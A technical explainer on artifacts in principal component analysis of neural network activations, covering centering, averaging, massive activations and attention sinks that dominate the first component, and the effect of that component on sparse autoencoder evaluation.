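# Artifacts of principal component analysis applied to neural network activations

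## What principal component analysis measures in a network's activations

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method for describing a cloud of points in many dimensions with a small number of directions. It finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on until no spread is left. The statisticians Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling introduced the method, and Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, call it one of the oldest and most widely used ways to make a large data set readable.

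Researchers apply principal component analysis (PCA) to a neural network's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes between its input and its output. An activation in a modern language model has thousands of coordinates, and researchers often use PCA to plot activations in two dimensions, using the two leading components. In such a plot, one direction may hold nearly all the variation, or the points may form clusters or a loop. These patterns may reflect something the network has learned, but they can also have other causes. A few extreme values can produce a dominant direction, and so can the choice of what to subtract from the data beforehand. Sampling noise can produce clusters, and points that change little from one to the next produce smooth curves. Interpreting the plot correctly therefore requires knowing what PCA computes and which table of numbers the analyst gave it.

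### Activations and the residual stream

Much of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and maps each token to a vector, called its embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between different tokens' vectors, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each vector separately. After the last block, a final step turns each vector into a prediction of the next token.

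Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector for each token the residual stream. Layers change it only by addition: each one computes something from a linear projection of the stream and adds the result back. After layer ℓ, the stream for a given token is therefore a sum,

x_ℓ = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer ℓ,

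and two neighboring layers share every term of that sum but one. The design also singles out no particular axes. One could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get the same behavior from the network. Individual coordinates therefore have no guaranteed meaning, which is part of the appeal of a method that takes its axes from the data.

The residual stream has 768 coordinates in GPT-2, a small model often used in experiments, and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers can also record activations elsewhere in the network. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) recorded activations at six points in every block: two in the residual stream, two at the rescaled inputs to the attention layer and the MLP, and two at the outputs of those layers before they are added to the stream. "PCA of layer 10"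 can thus refer to quite different sets of vectors, and the principal components of one set need not resemble those of another.

### From data matrix to components

Take a toy network whose activations have two coordinates, and suppose that four tokens give the activations (7, 5), (3, 1), (6, 2) and (4, 4). Stacked as rows, they form the data matrix, with n = 4 rows and d = 2 columns. Centering comes next. The mean activation is (5, 3), and subtracting it from every row leaves (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Write X for this centered matrix. The covariance matrix

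C = XᵀX / (n − 1)

holds the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. In the toy data both variances are 10/3 and the covariance is 2.

The first principal component, PC1, is the vector v of length 1 for which the scores Xv, the coordinates of the points along v, have the greatest variance. That variance equals vᵀCv. Maximizing it while holding the length of v at 1 leads to the equation

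Cv = λv,

so v is an eigenvector of C, a direction that C stretches by a factor λ without turning it. The eigenvalue λ is itself the variance of the scores. PC2 is the eigenvector with the second-largest eigenvalue, and so on down. Dividing an eigenvalue by the sum of all of them gives the component's explained variance.

For the toy data, PC1 is (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue 16/3, and PC2 is (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue 4/3. PC1 explains 80% of the variance and PC2 the other 20%. The four tokens have scores of 2.83, −2.83, 0 and 0 on PC1, and 0, 0, 1.41 and −1.41 on PC2. A plot of these scores shows the original four points, shifted so that their mean is at the origin and rotated by 45 degrees. The sign of each component is arbitrary, because if v satisfies the equation, so does −v.

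Researchers often want one number for how many components matter. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses the smallest number of components whose explained variance adds up to a chosen share of the total, such as 98%. Jolliffe and Cadima describe 70% as a common but subjective cut-off. The participation ratio is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares, which is 1.47 in the toy data. The effective rank is usually defined as the exponential of the entropy of the explained-variance shares, which is 1.65 in the same data.

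### The same components from the Gram matrix

There is a second route to the scores. The covariance matrix compares coordinates with each other; the Gram matrix, K = XXᵀ, compares data points, since its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of activation i with activation j. To see how the two relate, start from Cv = λv, which is the same as XᵀXv = (n − 1)λv, and multiply both sides by X:

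XXᵀ(Xv) = (n − 1)λ(Xv).

The vector of scores Xv is therefore an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue (n − 1)λ, provided λ is nonzero. Its squared length is also (n − 1)λ, so it is nonzero whenever λ is. Similarly, multiplying an eigenvector of K that has a nonzero eigenvalue by Xᵀ gives an eigenvector of C. So XᵀX and XXᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, which are n − 1 times those of C.

In the toy data, each of the first two points has an inner product of 8 with itself and −8 with the other. For the last two points, these values are 2 and −2, and every product across the pairs is zero. The 4 × 4 matrix of these inner products has eigenvalues 16, 4, 0 and 0, three times those of C. The eigenvector for 16 is (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2, and multiplying it by √16 recovers the PC1 scores.

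The shape in a PCA plot depends only on the inner products between the points, so it can be predicted from how similar each pair of activations is, without knowing their coordinates. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that a centered matrix with n rows can have at most n − 1 components with any variance, however many dimensions the network has.

### Three data matrices that share a name

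Papers describe at least three different tables as "activations" before running PCA on them.

The most common table has one row per token, all taken at one layer. For example, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, took the residual stream after the middle block of ten language models, mostly on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. These rows are roughly exchangeable, meaning that a shuffled table would look like the original. They are not fully exchangeable because tokens from the same passage have related activations. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, found that the average inner product between activations at two positions in a text falls off with distance more slowly in deeper layers. A thousand tokens from one document therefore carry less independent information than a thousand tokens from different documents, and the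 gap probably widens with depth.

PCA can also be applied to a layer trajectory, where the rows are successive layers and each row is the residual stream at that layer, either for one token or averaged over many inputs. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) followed the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B across layers and described its path through 4,096 dimensions as remarkably low-dimensional, based on PCA and a network trained to compress the activations. This is partly unavoidable for any single trajectory, because it has so few rows. A model with 32 blocks gives 33 rows, counting the embedding, so 32 components capture all the variance regardless of what the model has learned.

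The rows of a trajectory are also ordered, and each is the previous row plus some change. PCA ignores this order, so shuffling the rows leaves the components the same. But because each row builds on the last, neighboring layers tend to have similar entries in the Gram matrix. That similarity alone produces a smooth path when an analyst joins the points from first layer to last. Even a random walk, which involves no learning, yields components shaped like sine waves.

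In the remaining kind of table, each row is the mean of many activations for one concept, condition or role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built one to study the characters a language model can play. They listed 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 responses for each by combining five instructions with 240 questions. A second model judged how fully each response stayed in role. The researchers averaged the residual stream over the response tokens, separately for full and partial role-play, which gave 377 to 463 mean vectors for each of three models. Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance among these vectors.

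Averaging changes what "variance" refers to. The covariance of a large set of activations splits into two parts,

C(total) = C(between concepts) + C(within concepts),

and a table of means retains the part between concepts, plus a remnant of the other part that shrinks as each mean takes in more data. Suppose that concepts differ along some direction with a variance of 1, while activations within a concept vary along it with a variance of 9. That direction might explain nearly everything in the table of means, and yet nine tenths of the variation along it has nothing to do with which concept is present.

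Researchers may average activations before PCA to remove variance they don't want to study. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) averaged activations over repeated games for each combination of round, choice, reasoning level and layer, because PCA on the individual games would have mixed several sources of variance and hidden the round-by-round pattern. The resulting percentages of variance explained apply only to the averages.

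Rows of means may have an order, as months and years do, or none, as with roles. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies why language models arrange the months in a circle and the years along a smooth curve.

### From the plot to a claim

People use the first principal component (PC1) to support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the activations in this sample vary most along PC1. This is true by the definition of PC1, unless there is a programming error.

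PC1 is the direction along which the sampled activations vary most, but the network's activations in general may vary most along a different one, because PC1 depends on the sample. If the first two tokens are removed from the toy data, the mean stays the same, but all the remaining variation is along (1, −1), so PC1 turns by 90 degrees and explains 100% of the variance. PCA on real models can be nearly as sensitive. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 97% of the variance in their Llama-3.1-8B sample, but only 3% once they excluded the first position of each text, where this model's massive activations (extremely large values in a few coordinates) mainly occur. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 still held 99.7% after the same exclusion, so PC1's share of the variance in the full sample doesn't show how much it depends on the first position.

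The role vectors show a milder form of the same issue. The components of Lu and colleagues' role table explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in 18,777 ordinary chat responses. That is a substantial share for directions chosen to separate roles such as bard and consultant, but most of the variance in everyday use lies elsewhere, probably in the content and syntax of the responses, as the researchers suggest.

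The strongest claim is that the network uses the direction in its computation, so that changing the score would change the output in a particular way. Variance alone cannot establish this. Suppose the toy network's output depends only on the difference between its two coordinates. Then the output depends only on PC2, even though PC1 accounts for 80% of the variance. In *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, Shlens (2014) lists "large variances have important structure" as one of PCA's assumptions and calls it strong and sometimes incorrect.

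*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), drawing on experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), describes a small network trained to report two properties of its input independently. The easy property was a simple linear function of the input, and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network reported both correctly on inputs it had never seen, yet in the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. The leading components clearly separated the inputs by the easy property but showed almost nothing of the hard one. The output layer classified both properties linearly, so a difference in how it used them cannot explain the gap. Part of the gap came from the order in which the network learned the properties, and training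 on the hard one first narrowed it.

There are similar cases in language models, but the evidence is weaker. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a linear classifier could tell from a model's activations whether material had appeared earlier or later in training, even though the two groups overlapped in a plot of PC1 against PC2. This shows that the information is present in low-variance directions, but not that the model uses it.

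In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) removed low-variance directions from GPT-2's activations. Two of the 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance after block 3. Keeping only the top 8 dimensions in blocks 3 to 8, with about 95% of the variance, raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 dimensions, with about 99.9% of the variance, still raised it to 145. The discarded directions therefore matter a great deal, but the experiment doesn't show whether the leading directions matter too. Salfati's account is weak on this point because it defines importance as variance multiplied by sensitivity and reports that sensitivity is about equal in all directions. That would make the high-variance directions the most important, despite the paper's title.

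Testing whether a direction affects a model's output requires changing the activations along it and observing the result. Lu and colleagues did this for the difference between a model's default assistant persona and the average role. This direction closely resembled PC1, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities. The researchers still recommend computing the difference directly, because PC1 is not guaranteed to align with it in other models.

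### What counts as an artifact

A feature of a PCA result is an artifact if the analyst's choices, the sampling or a generic property of the data would produce it even without the claimed structure. A component is therefore an artifact only in relation to a claim. PC1 of Delisle and Tan's Llama sample describes that sample correctly, but it would be an artifact in a paper that presented it as the main axis of word meaning. Recomputing it more carefully would not help, because the error would be in inferring the claim from the component.

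Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, illustrate the problem with three data sets in the plane that have the same principal components. The first is a single oval cloud of points with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the second is several such clouds, and the third is a line drawing of a dinosaur. The components capture all the structure in the single cloud. For the other two data sets, they suggest axes that had no role in generating the data, and they don't reveal the clusters or the outline.

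Datasets with very different shapes can give the same PCA result because PCA uses only the mean and the covariance matrix. Stretching and shearing can give any set of points in the plane any chosen covariance matrix, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. Points that form a dinosaur will still form a dinosaur afterward, though a slightly distorted one. Shlens gives a simpler example, a rider on a Ferris wheel. One number, the angle of the wheel, completely describes the rider's position. But over a full turn the horizontal and vertical coordinates have equal variance and zero covariance, so PCA returns two components that each explain 50% of the variance, and any other pair of perpendicular axes would do just as well.

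In these two-dimensional examples, the score plot is just the data rotated, so the dinosaur is still visible and nobody would be misled for long. With 4,096 dimensions, the plot of PC1 against PC2 is only a projection, and many different arrangements of points can produce the same plot.

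## How a few very large activations take over the first component

Language models very often have a few tokens whose activations lie extremely far from all the others. PC1 then points from the main cloud of activations toward those few tokens, whatever the cloud's shape. It can account for more than 90% of the variance and still carry almost no information about the content of the text.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

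Massive activations are extremely large values in a few coordinates. They occur at only a few token positions, usually the first token of a text and sometimes delimiters such as periods and newlines. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier measurements in which single coordinates were 1,000 to 1,000,000 times their typical size.

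These values appear suddenly. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked them through Qwen3-4B, where the first token's activation is about as large as the other tokens' until layer 7. In that layer, the rescaling step before the MLP enlarges the first token's activation more than the rest, and the MLP then multiplies the difference, making that activation hundreds of times larger than its neighbors'. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so the large vector persists. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports the same persistence in a small GPT, in Pythia-160M and in vision transformers. Without residual connections, massive activations still appeared in early layers but mostly did not spread to later ones.

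In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that attention therefore applies the same linear transformation to the first token in every prompt, which pushes it toward a direction that a later MLP strongly amplifies. Delimiters can be pushed toward the same direction because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers. Shi and colleagues found that the resulting vector's length and direction stayed nearly the same across inputs from different tasks and across the middle layers.

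Massive activations occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little content. An attention head's weights over the available tokens must sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when the head has nothing useful to add. Many heads put it on the first token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe this as roughly equivalent to doing nothing, because the vector the head copies from that token is close to zero. In Shi and colleagues' measurements, the sinks appeared one layer after the massive activation.

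### Why one large row forces a large component

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much a single large token must dominate. Take the activations of one text at one layer and stack them, without centering, as the rows x₀, x₁, …, x_{T−1} of a matrix X, where x₀ belongs to the first token. The bound uses four quantities:

- M = ‖x₀‖², the squared length of the first token's activation
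- R = Σ_{i≥1} ‖xᵢ‖², the total squared length of all the other activations
- θᵢ, the angle between x₀ and xᵢ
- α = (1/R) Σ_{i≥1} ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ, the fraction of R that lies along the direction of x₀

Let σ₁ be the largest singular value of X. Its square is the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, which is also the greatest value that ‖Xv‖² can take for a vector v of length 1. The theorem states that

σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

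To prove it, try one particular direction, v = x₀/‖x₀‖. Since σ₁² is a maximum over all directions, it is at least as large as the value for this one:

σ₁² ≥ ‖Xv‖² = Σᵢ (xᵢ · x₀)² / ‖x₀‖².

The term for i = 0 equals ‖x₀‖², which is M. For every other i, the inner product xᵢ · x₀ is ‖xᵢ‖‖x₀‖cos θᵢ, so the term equals ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ. These other terms add up to αR.

The squared singular values sum to M + R, the total of all squared entries of X. Dividing by that total and writing c = M/R gives a bound on the first component's share:

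p₁ ≥ (M + αR)/(M + R) = (c + α)/(c + 1).

Suppose a text has 512 tokens, and the first token's activation has length 100 while the other 511 have length 1. Then M = 10,000 and R = 511, so even with α = 0, the first component's share is at least 10,000/10,511, or about 95%. This lower bound rises quickly with the length of the first activation because lengths are squared. It is only about 16% when the first activation is 10 times as long as the others, but just over half when it is 23 times as long.

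This can happen even when the other tokens have nothing in common. If all 512 activations in the example are at right angles to each other, which is as spread out as 512 vectors can be, X has an effective rank of 1.64 and a participation ratio of 1.10. Deleting the first row raises both to 511.

In the middle layers of real models, the bound is nearly exact. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared it with measured values in Pythia 410M, averaged over 100 texts, and found that σ₁² closely followed M while αR stayed small. Across six models and about 7,500 math problems, the entropy of the singular-value shares fell in the same layers where the length of the first token's activation vector rose sharply, and the two changes had a correlation of −0.9.

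They also intervened in Llama 3 8B by deleting what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token, leaving the rest of the network alone. The first token's vector then stayed within about twice the length of the others. Entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the proportion of heads using the first token as a sink fell from at least 85% to zero. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B needed deletions in several layers because their massive activations build up in stages, so the single layer described by Shi and colleagues is probably not universal. In some models the sinks survived after the dominant direction had gone, so the connection with sinks is looser than the connection with entropy.

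The proof covers a single token with a massive activation. If there were several such tokens and their activations pointed in different directions, the variance would be spread over a few components instead of one, and the data would still appear low-dimensional.

### What centering changes

PCA normally subtracts the mean first, whereas the theorem concerns X as it stands. A similar argument works for centered data. Let m be the mean of the other T − 1 activations, and let X_c be the centered matrix. Then

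X_cᵀX_c = ((T − 1)/T)(x₀ − m)(x₀ − m)ᵀ + S,

where S describes the spread of the other activations around m. Trying the direction of x₀ − m shows that the largest eigenvalue is at least ((T − 1)/T)‖x₀ − m‖². With 512 tokens, centering thus takes only 1/512 off the contribution of the outlier. If m is zero in the example above, the guaranteed share is still 95%. Centering can even raise it. If the ordinary tokens share a mean of length 0.8 at right angles to x₀, subtracting the overall mean removes most of their squared length and almost none of the outlier's, and the guaranteed share becomes 98%.

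A typical sample pools many texts, each with its own massive token. Because those tokens have nearly the same vector, one can treat them as a tight cluster that makes up a fraction f of the sample, at a distance D from the mean of the ordinary tokens. Let V be the average squared distance of a token from the mean of its own group, and w₁ the share of variance along PC1. If the tokens vary little within their groups along the line between the two means, then

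w₁/(1 − w₁) ≈ f(1 − f)D²/V.

When every row is a massive token, f = 1 and centering removes the direction entirely. The left-hand side is proportional to f when massive tokens are rare, so PC1's share should depend on how long the texts are.

Measurements by Delisle and Tan agree with this. In one middle layer of Pythia-160M, PC1 held 88% of the variance when they cut text into chunks of 128 tokens, 67% with chunks of 512, and 33% with 2,049-token contexts. The ratio of PC1's variance to the remaining variance, w₁/(1 − w₁), was therefore 7.1, 2.0 and 0.49. If each chunk has the same number of massive tokens, making the chunks four times as long should divide this ratio by four, and it fell by factors of 3.5 and 4.0.

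A small fraction of tokens can dominate PC1 if the distance D is large enough. In GPT-2, 1.4% of the tokens in the test sample had very large activations, and PC1 accounted for 96.9% of the variance. By the same formula, this requires D to be about 47 times the typical spread √V. For Qwen-2.5-7B, where 1.9% of tokens had very large activations and PC1 accounted for 99.9% of the variance, D must be about 220 times the spread.

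### Dropping the first token

Delisle and Tan ran PCA on activations from ten models in the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. PC1 accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. They then recomputed the components for six of the models without the first position of each passage. For two of those six, they also repeated the analysis without the special marker that the tokenizer normally puts at the start of a text.

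| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share, first position excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start marker | 8.8% | 8.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all of the very large activations occur at the first token. The Pythia models and Qwen apparently also have them at other positions. About 1.3% of the tokens in such a sample are first tokens, while very large activations occur at 1.4% of tokens in GPT-2 and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B.

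Excluding the first position is therefore a useful check, but it doesn't reliably fix the problem. In the Llama rows, without the start marker, large activations evidently turn up at later positions and the first component remains dominant. In Gemma-2-2B, excluding all special tokens as well as the first position reduced the first component's share to 14.9%. It is safer to look directly at the lengths of the activations and see which tokens stand out.

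Delisle and Tan also measured PC1's share at different layers of Pythia-160M. It was 5% in the embedding, 21% after layer 1, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. It stayed near or above 90% through layer 7, then fell to 45% by layer 10. After the final normalization, which rescales each activation before the model predicts the next token, it was 6%. In three copies of the network with random weights, PC1's share did not exceed about 5% at any layer, so the dominant component comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

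### How a score of 99.96% can hide a poor reconstruction

A dominant component also distorts any score that averages over variance. Delisle and Tan showed this with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one recognizable feature of the text. The usual quality score is the fraction of variance the reconstruction explains.

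Let F be the fraction left unexplained. Errors along PC1 and errors at right angles to it add up separately, so

F(total) = w₁ F(PC1) + (1 − w₁) F(rest).

The autoencoders rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, which makes the first term negligible. What remains is

F(rest) ≈ F(total)/(1 − w₁).

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 99.888%, so the factor 1/(1 − w₁) is about 890. The autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance, but multiplying the unexplained 0.037% by 890 shows that it missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. In GPT-2 the factor is 32, so a total error of 0.44% corresponds to 14% outside PC1. The approximation held to within 0.2% in all nine models where it was checked.

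PC1 also made the dictionaries unstable across training runs. An autoencoder can rebuild a single dominant direction with one dictionary entry that points along it, or with several tilted entries whose sideways parts cancel. The researchers' main training objective scores these solutions equally, so each run produced a different one. The tilted entries ranked highest when the researchers measured how much removing each entry worsened the model's predictions. In the worst affected models, about 47 of the 50 most important entries had no counterpart in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 entries chosen at random.

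To fix this, they subtracted the PC1 part of each activation, trained the autoencoder on the remainder, and then added the PC1 part back. In the affected models, the share of top-50 entries that recurred across runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models. Replacing Qwen's original activations with the reconstruction damaged its predictions 44% less than before.

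The improvement has limits. Across the whole dictionary, the proportion of entries that recurred remained between 44% and 68%. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, automatically written descriptions of the top entries became less accurate. Removing PC1 thus solves the problem that PC1 caused and leaves the general instability of these dictionaries in place. (Removing leading components or standardizing coordinates as a general preprocessing step has side effects of its own.)

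### Milder outliers at the last layer

Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, found much less concentration. They proposed effective rank and participation ratio as measures for comparing models, and checked whether a few outlier dimensions (coordinates with far more variance than the rest) were driving the results. In eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the largest coordinate held 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17%, and the top five together held 19%. Limiting those five coordinates to within three standard deviations of their means did not change the models' ranking.

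These results conflict less than they appear to. Their shares are for single coordinates, but a principal component can combine many coordinates, so PC1's share is at least as large as any coordinate's. More importantly, their standard measurements come from the last layer, where PC1 has usually lost its dominance. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that ordinary tokens' activations grow toward the end of the network until they are comparable in length to the first token's. Pythia-160M's 6% after the final normalization fits this pattern.

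Chakraborty and colleagues' results for the middle layers resemble Delisle and Tan's. Both measures fell to their lowest possible value in all eight models, which means one direction held essentially all the variance. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that the measures therefore can't distinguish one model from another in these layers.

Their robustness check would probably not have helped there either, because a large outlier inflates the standard deviation that sets the clipping limit. Suppose that 1% of tokens share one huge value in a coordinate, and that this coordinate holds 99% of the total variance. Clipping at three standard deviations then reduces the huge value to about 30% of its original size, and the coordinate still holds about 90% of the variance. The check supports rankings based on the last layer, but it provides little evidence about effective rank at middle depth.

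### The dispute over the word "artifact"

Some researchers think massive activations are a side effect of the transformer's design that the computation doesn't need. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested one version of this view, that models create them because a single residual stream has no protected place for a constant signal. If so, a network with such a place shouldn't need them. The modified network had two streams, one that layers could freely overwrite and one that they could only add to, and it made its predictions from the second. Massive activations appeared anyway, which counts against this explanation but leaves open whether some other design would prevent them.

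In the image model DINOv2, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 96% of the variance among image patches. In a version with extra "register" tokens, which give the network somewhere else to store very large activations, the share was 4%. This suggests that the large activations serve a function that the network can carry out in the register tokens, which the analyst leaves out of the PCA.

Experiments give strong evidence that trained language models depend on the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan replaced every token's PC1 score with the average score. Perplexity rose by a factor of 2.2 in GPT-2, 7.5 in Llama-3.1-8B and about 350 in Qwen-2.5-7B, whereas doing the same to a random direction changed it by less than 1%. When they instead removed the PC1 direction from the output of one early MLP in Llama, perplexity rose about 4,000-fold. Restoring the original PC1 score in the middle layer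 barely helped, because the layers in between had already run without the signal they depend on.

A variant of the experiment replaced each token's PC1 score with the average score for its position in the text, instead of the overall average. GPT-2 and Llama then performed almost as well as before. Their performance depends on the first token having its usual huge value, and hardly at all on differences between texts. In Qwen, perplexity still rose about sixfold, as would be expected if the positions of some of its massive tokens vary from text to text.

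PC1 contains little information about content. In Pythia-1.4B, its score correlated above 0.999 with the length of the activation. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion on averaged activations from eight models. With the full activations, accuracy averaged 79% to 86%. Removing PC1 changed this by less than 0.2 percentage points, and using PC1 alone gave 38% to 40%, compared with about 35% for random guessing. PC1 was also nearly useless for predicting how common the current token was. It predicted how surprising the next token was somewhat better, explaining 32% of the variation in Llama and 15% to 19% in the two Gemma models, but 6% or less in the others.

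Much of the disagreement over whether massive activations are an artifact comes from using the word in two senses. They are an artifact in the sense that PC1 is not an axis of meaning, because a constant offset on a few tokens would produce the component whatever the other tokens represented, but not in the sense that the network as trained could do without them. Shi and colleagues weakened the massive token's fixed direction at the input to attention and saw small gains on several benchmarks. They recommend reducing the sinks' influence without eliminating the sinks.

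### Claims that middle layers are low-dimensional

Several researchers have concluded from the low entropy or effective rank of middle layers that the network compresses information there. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that transformers mix information in early layers, compress it in middle layers and refine it in late ones. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that the middle layers distill the input into compact, abstract signals.

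These measurements don't by themselves show that the content is low-dimensional. As in the example with 512 perpendicular activations, one long vector can bring the effective rank close to 1 without moving any other token. A better test is how the remaining variance is spread after the massive direction is removed. Delisle and Tan found that the next 64 components together explained only 31% of this remaining variance in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, compared with 46% in GPT-2 and 41% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The remaining variance is more concentrated than an even spread over all dimensions, but it is far from confined to one direction. This helps explain why GPT-2 broke down when Salfati kept only the 8 leading dimensions.

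Massive activations may also explain the timing of the supposed compression. In Chakraborty and colleagues' results, the Qwen models have high effective rank in early layers and low rank in the middle, whereas the Llama models start out low. They attribute the difference to the model family. To prevent massive activations, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to intervene in the first layer of Llama 3 8B, but in layers 3 and 4 of Qwen2 7B. Effective rank may be high in Qwen's early layers simply because the first token's activations have not yet become very large.

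A better argument that compression is useful comes from Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues. They found that simple classifiers work best on activations from 25% to 75% of the way through the network, where entropy is also lowest, and they suggest that the compression helps. But Delisle and Tan's classifiers, trained on middle layers, did equally well without PC1, so the information they used was outside the dominant direction. Massive activations might still help indirectly, perhaps by limiting how much attention mixes the other tokens. Testing that would require preventing massive activations from forming, then measuring the classifiers' accuracy and the effective rank of the ordinary tokens alone.

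## How centering and scaling choices change the components

Even without extreme tokens, PC1 depends on which vector an analyst subtracts from the activations before running PCA and whether they rescale the activations. Either choice can change PC1 completely, even if the network and the text stay the same.

### What the mean adds

An analyst who skips centering finds the eigenvectors of the second-moment matrix M = XᵀX/n, where the rows of X are the raw activations. To see what this matrix contains, write each activation as μ + zᵢ, where μ is the mean activation and the deviations zᵢ sum to zero. Multiplying out gives

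M = (1/n) Σᵢ (μ + zᵢ)(μ + zᵢ)ᵀ = C + μμᵀ,

because the cross terms all contain the sum of the deviations. Here C is the covariance matrix with n instead of n − 1 as its divisor.

The extra term adds ‖μ‖² along the direction of the mean and nothing at right angles to it. In the toy data with four tokens, the mean is (5, 3), so ‖μ‖² is 34, while the total variance is 5. Without centering, PC1 accounts for 97% of the sum of these two and lies about one degree from the direction of the mean. With centering, PC1 accounts for 80% of the variance and points along (1, 1), 14 degrees from the direction of the mean.

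*An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (Honeine, 2014) showed that the centered and uncentered eigenvalues interlace, with each centered eigenvalue lying between the uncentered eigenvalue of the same rank and the next one down. Centering can therefore lower the eigenvalue at a given rank but never raise it. If the first uncentered component is exactly parallel to the mean, the other components keep their directions after centering, and each moves up one rank when little variance remains along the mean. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) found that the first uncentered component was nearly parallel to the mean in practice, so centering made little difference to its results.

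In language models, the mean activation and PC1 can point in very different directions. *Centered Ablation* (2026) pooled activations from two classes of input in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The mean of one class had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.99 with the mean of all activations, but only 0.11 to 0.22 with PC1 of the centered data. An analyst who forgot to center these activations would probably have mistaken the direction of their mean for their main axis of variation.

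### Pooling groups with different means

In the same experiment, PC1 closely matched the difference between the two class means, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.99. PCA should give this result whenever a sample mixes groups whose means are far apart.

The covariance of a pooled sample has the same two parts as before, one within groups and one between them. Suppose that a fraction p of the rows comes from a group with mean μ₁ and the rest from a group with mean μ₂. Let δ = μ₁ − μ₂. The pooled mean is pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₂, so after centering the group means lie at (1 − p)δ and −pδ, a step that *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) also uses. Weighting each by its group's share gives the part between groups:

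p(1 − p)²δδᵀ + (1 − p)p²δδᵀ = p(1 − p)δδᵀ.

Pooling adds p(1 − p)‖δ‖² of variance along the line between the means. Massive tokens are one such group, so the same term appeared in their formula. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 1/4, when the groups are the same size, and falls to 0.0475 when one group supplies 5% of the rows. How the analyst samples the groups therefore partly determines how high δ ranks among the components.

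For example, suppose two equally sized groups of activations have 1,000 coordinates and a variance of 1 in every direction within each group. If their means are 10 apart, pooling them adds 25 to the variance along δ, which becomes PC1. The groups are then ten within-group standard deviations apart on PC1, even though PC1 explains only 26/1,025, or 2.5%, of the variance, so a low explained variance is not evidence against pooled groups.

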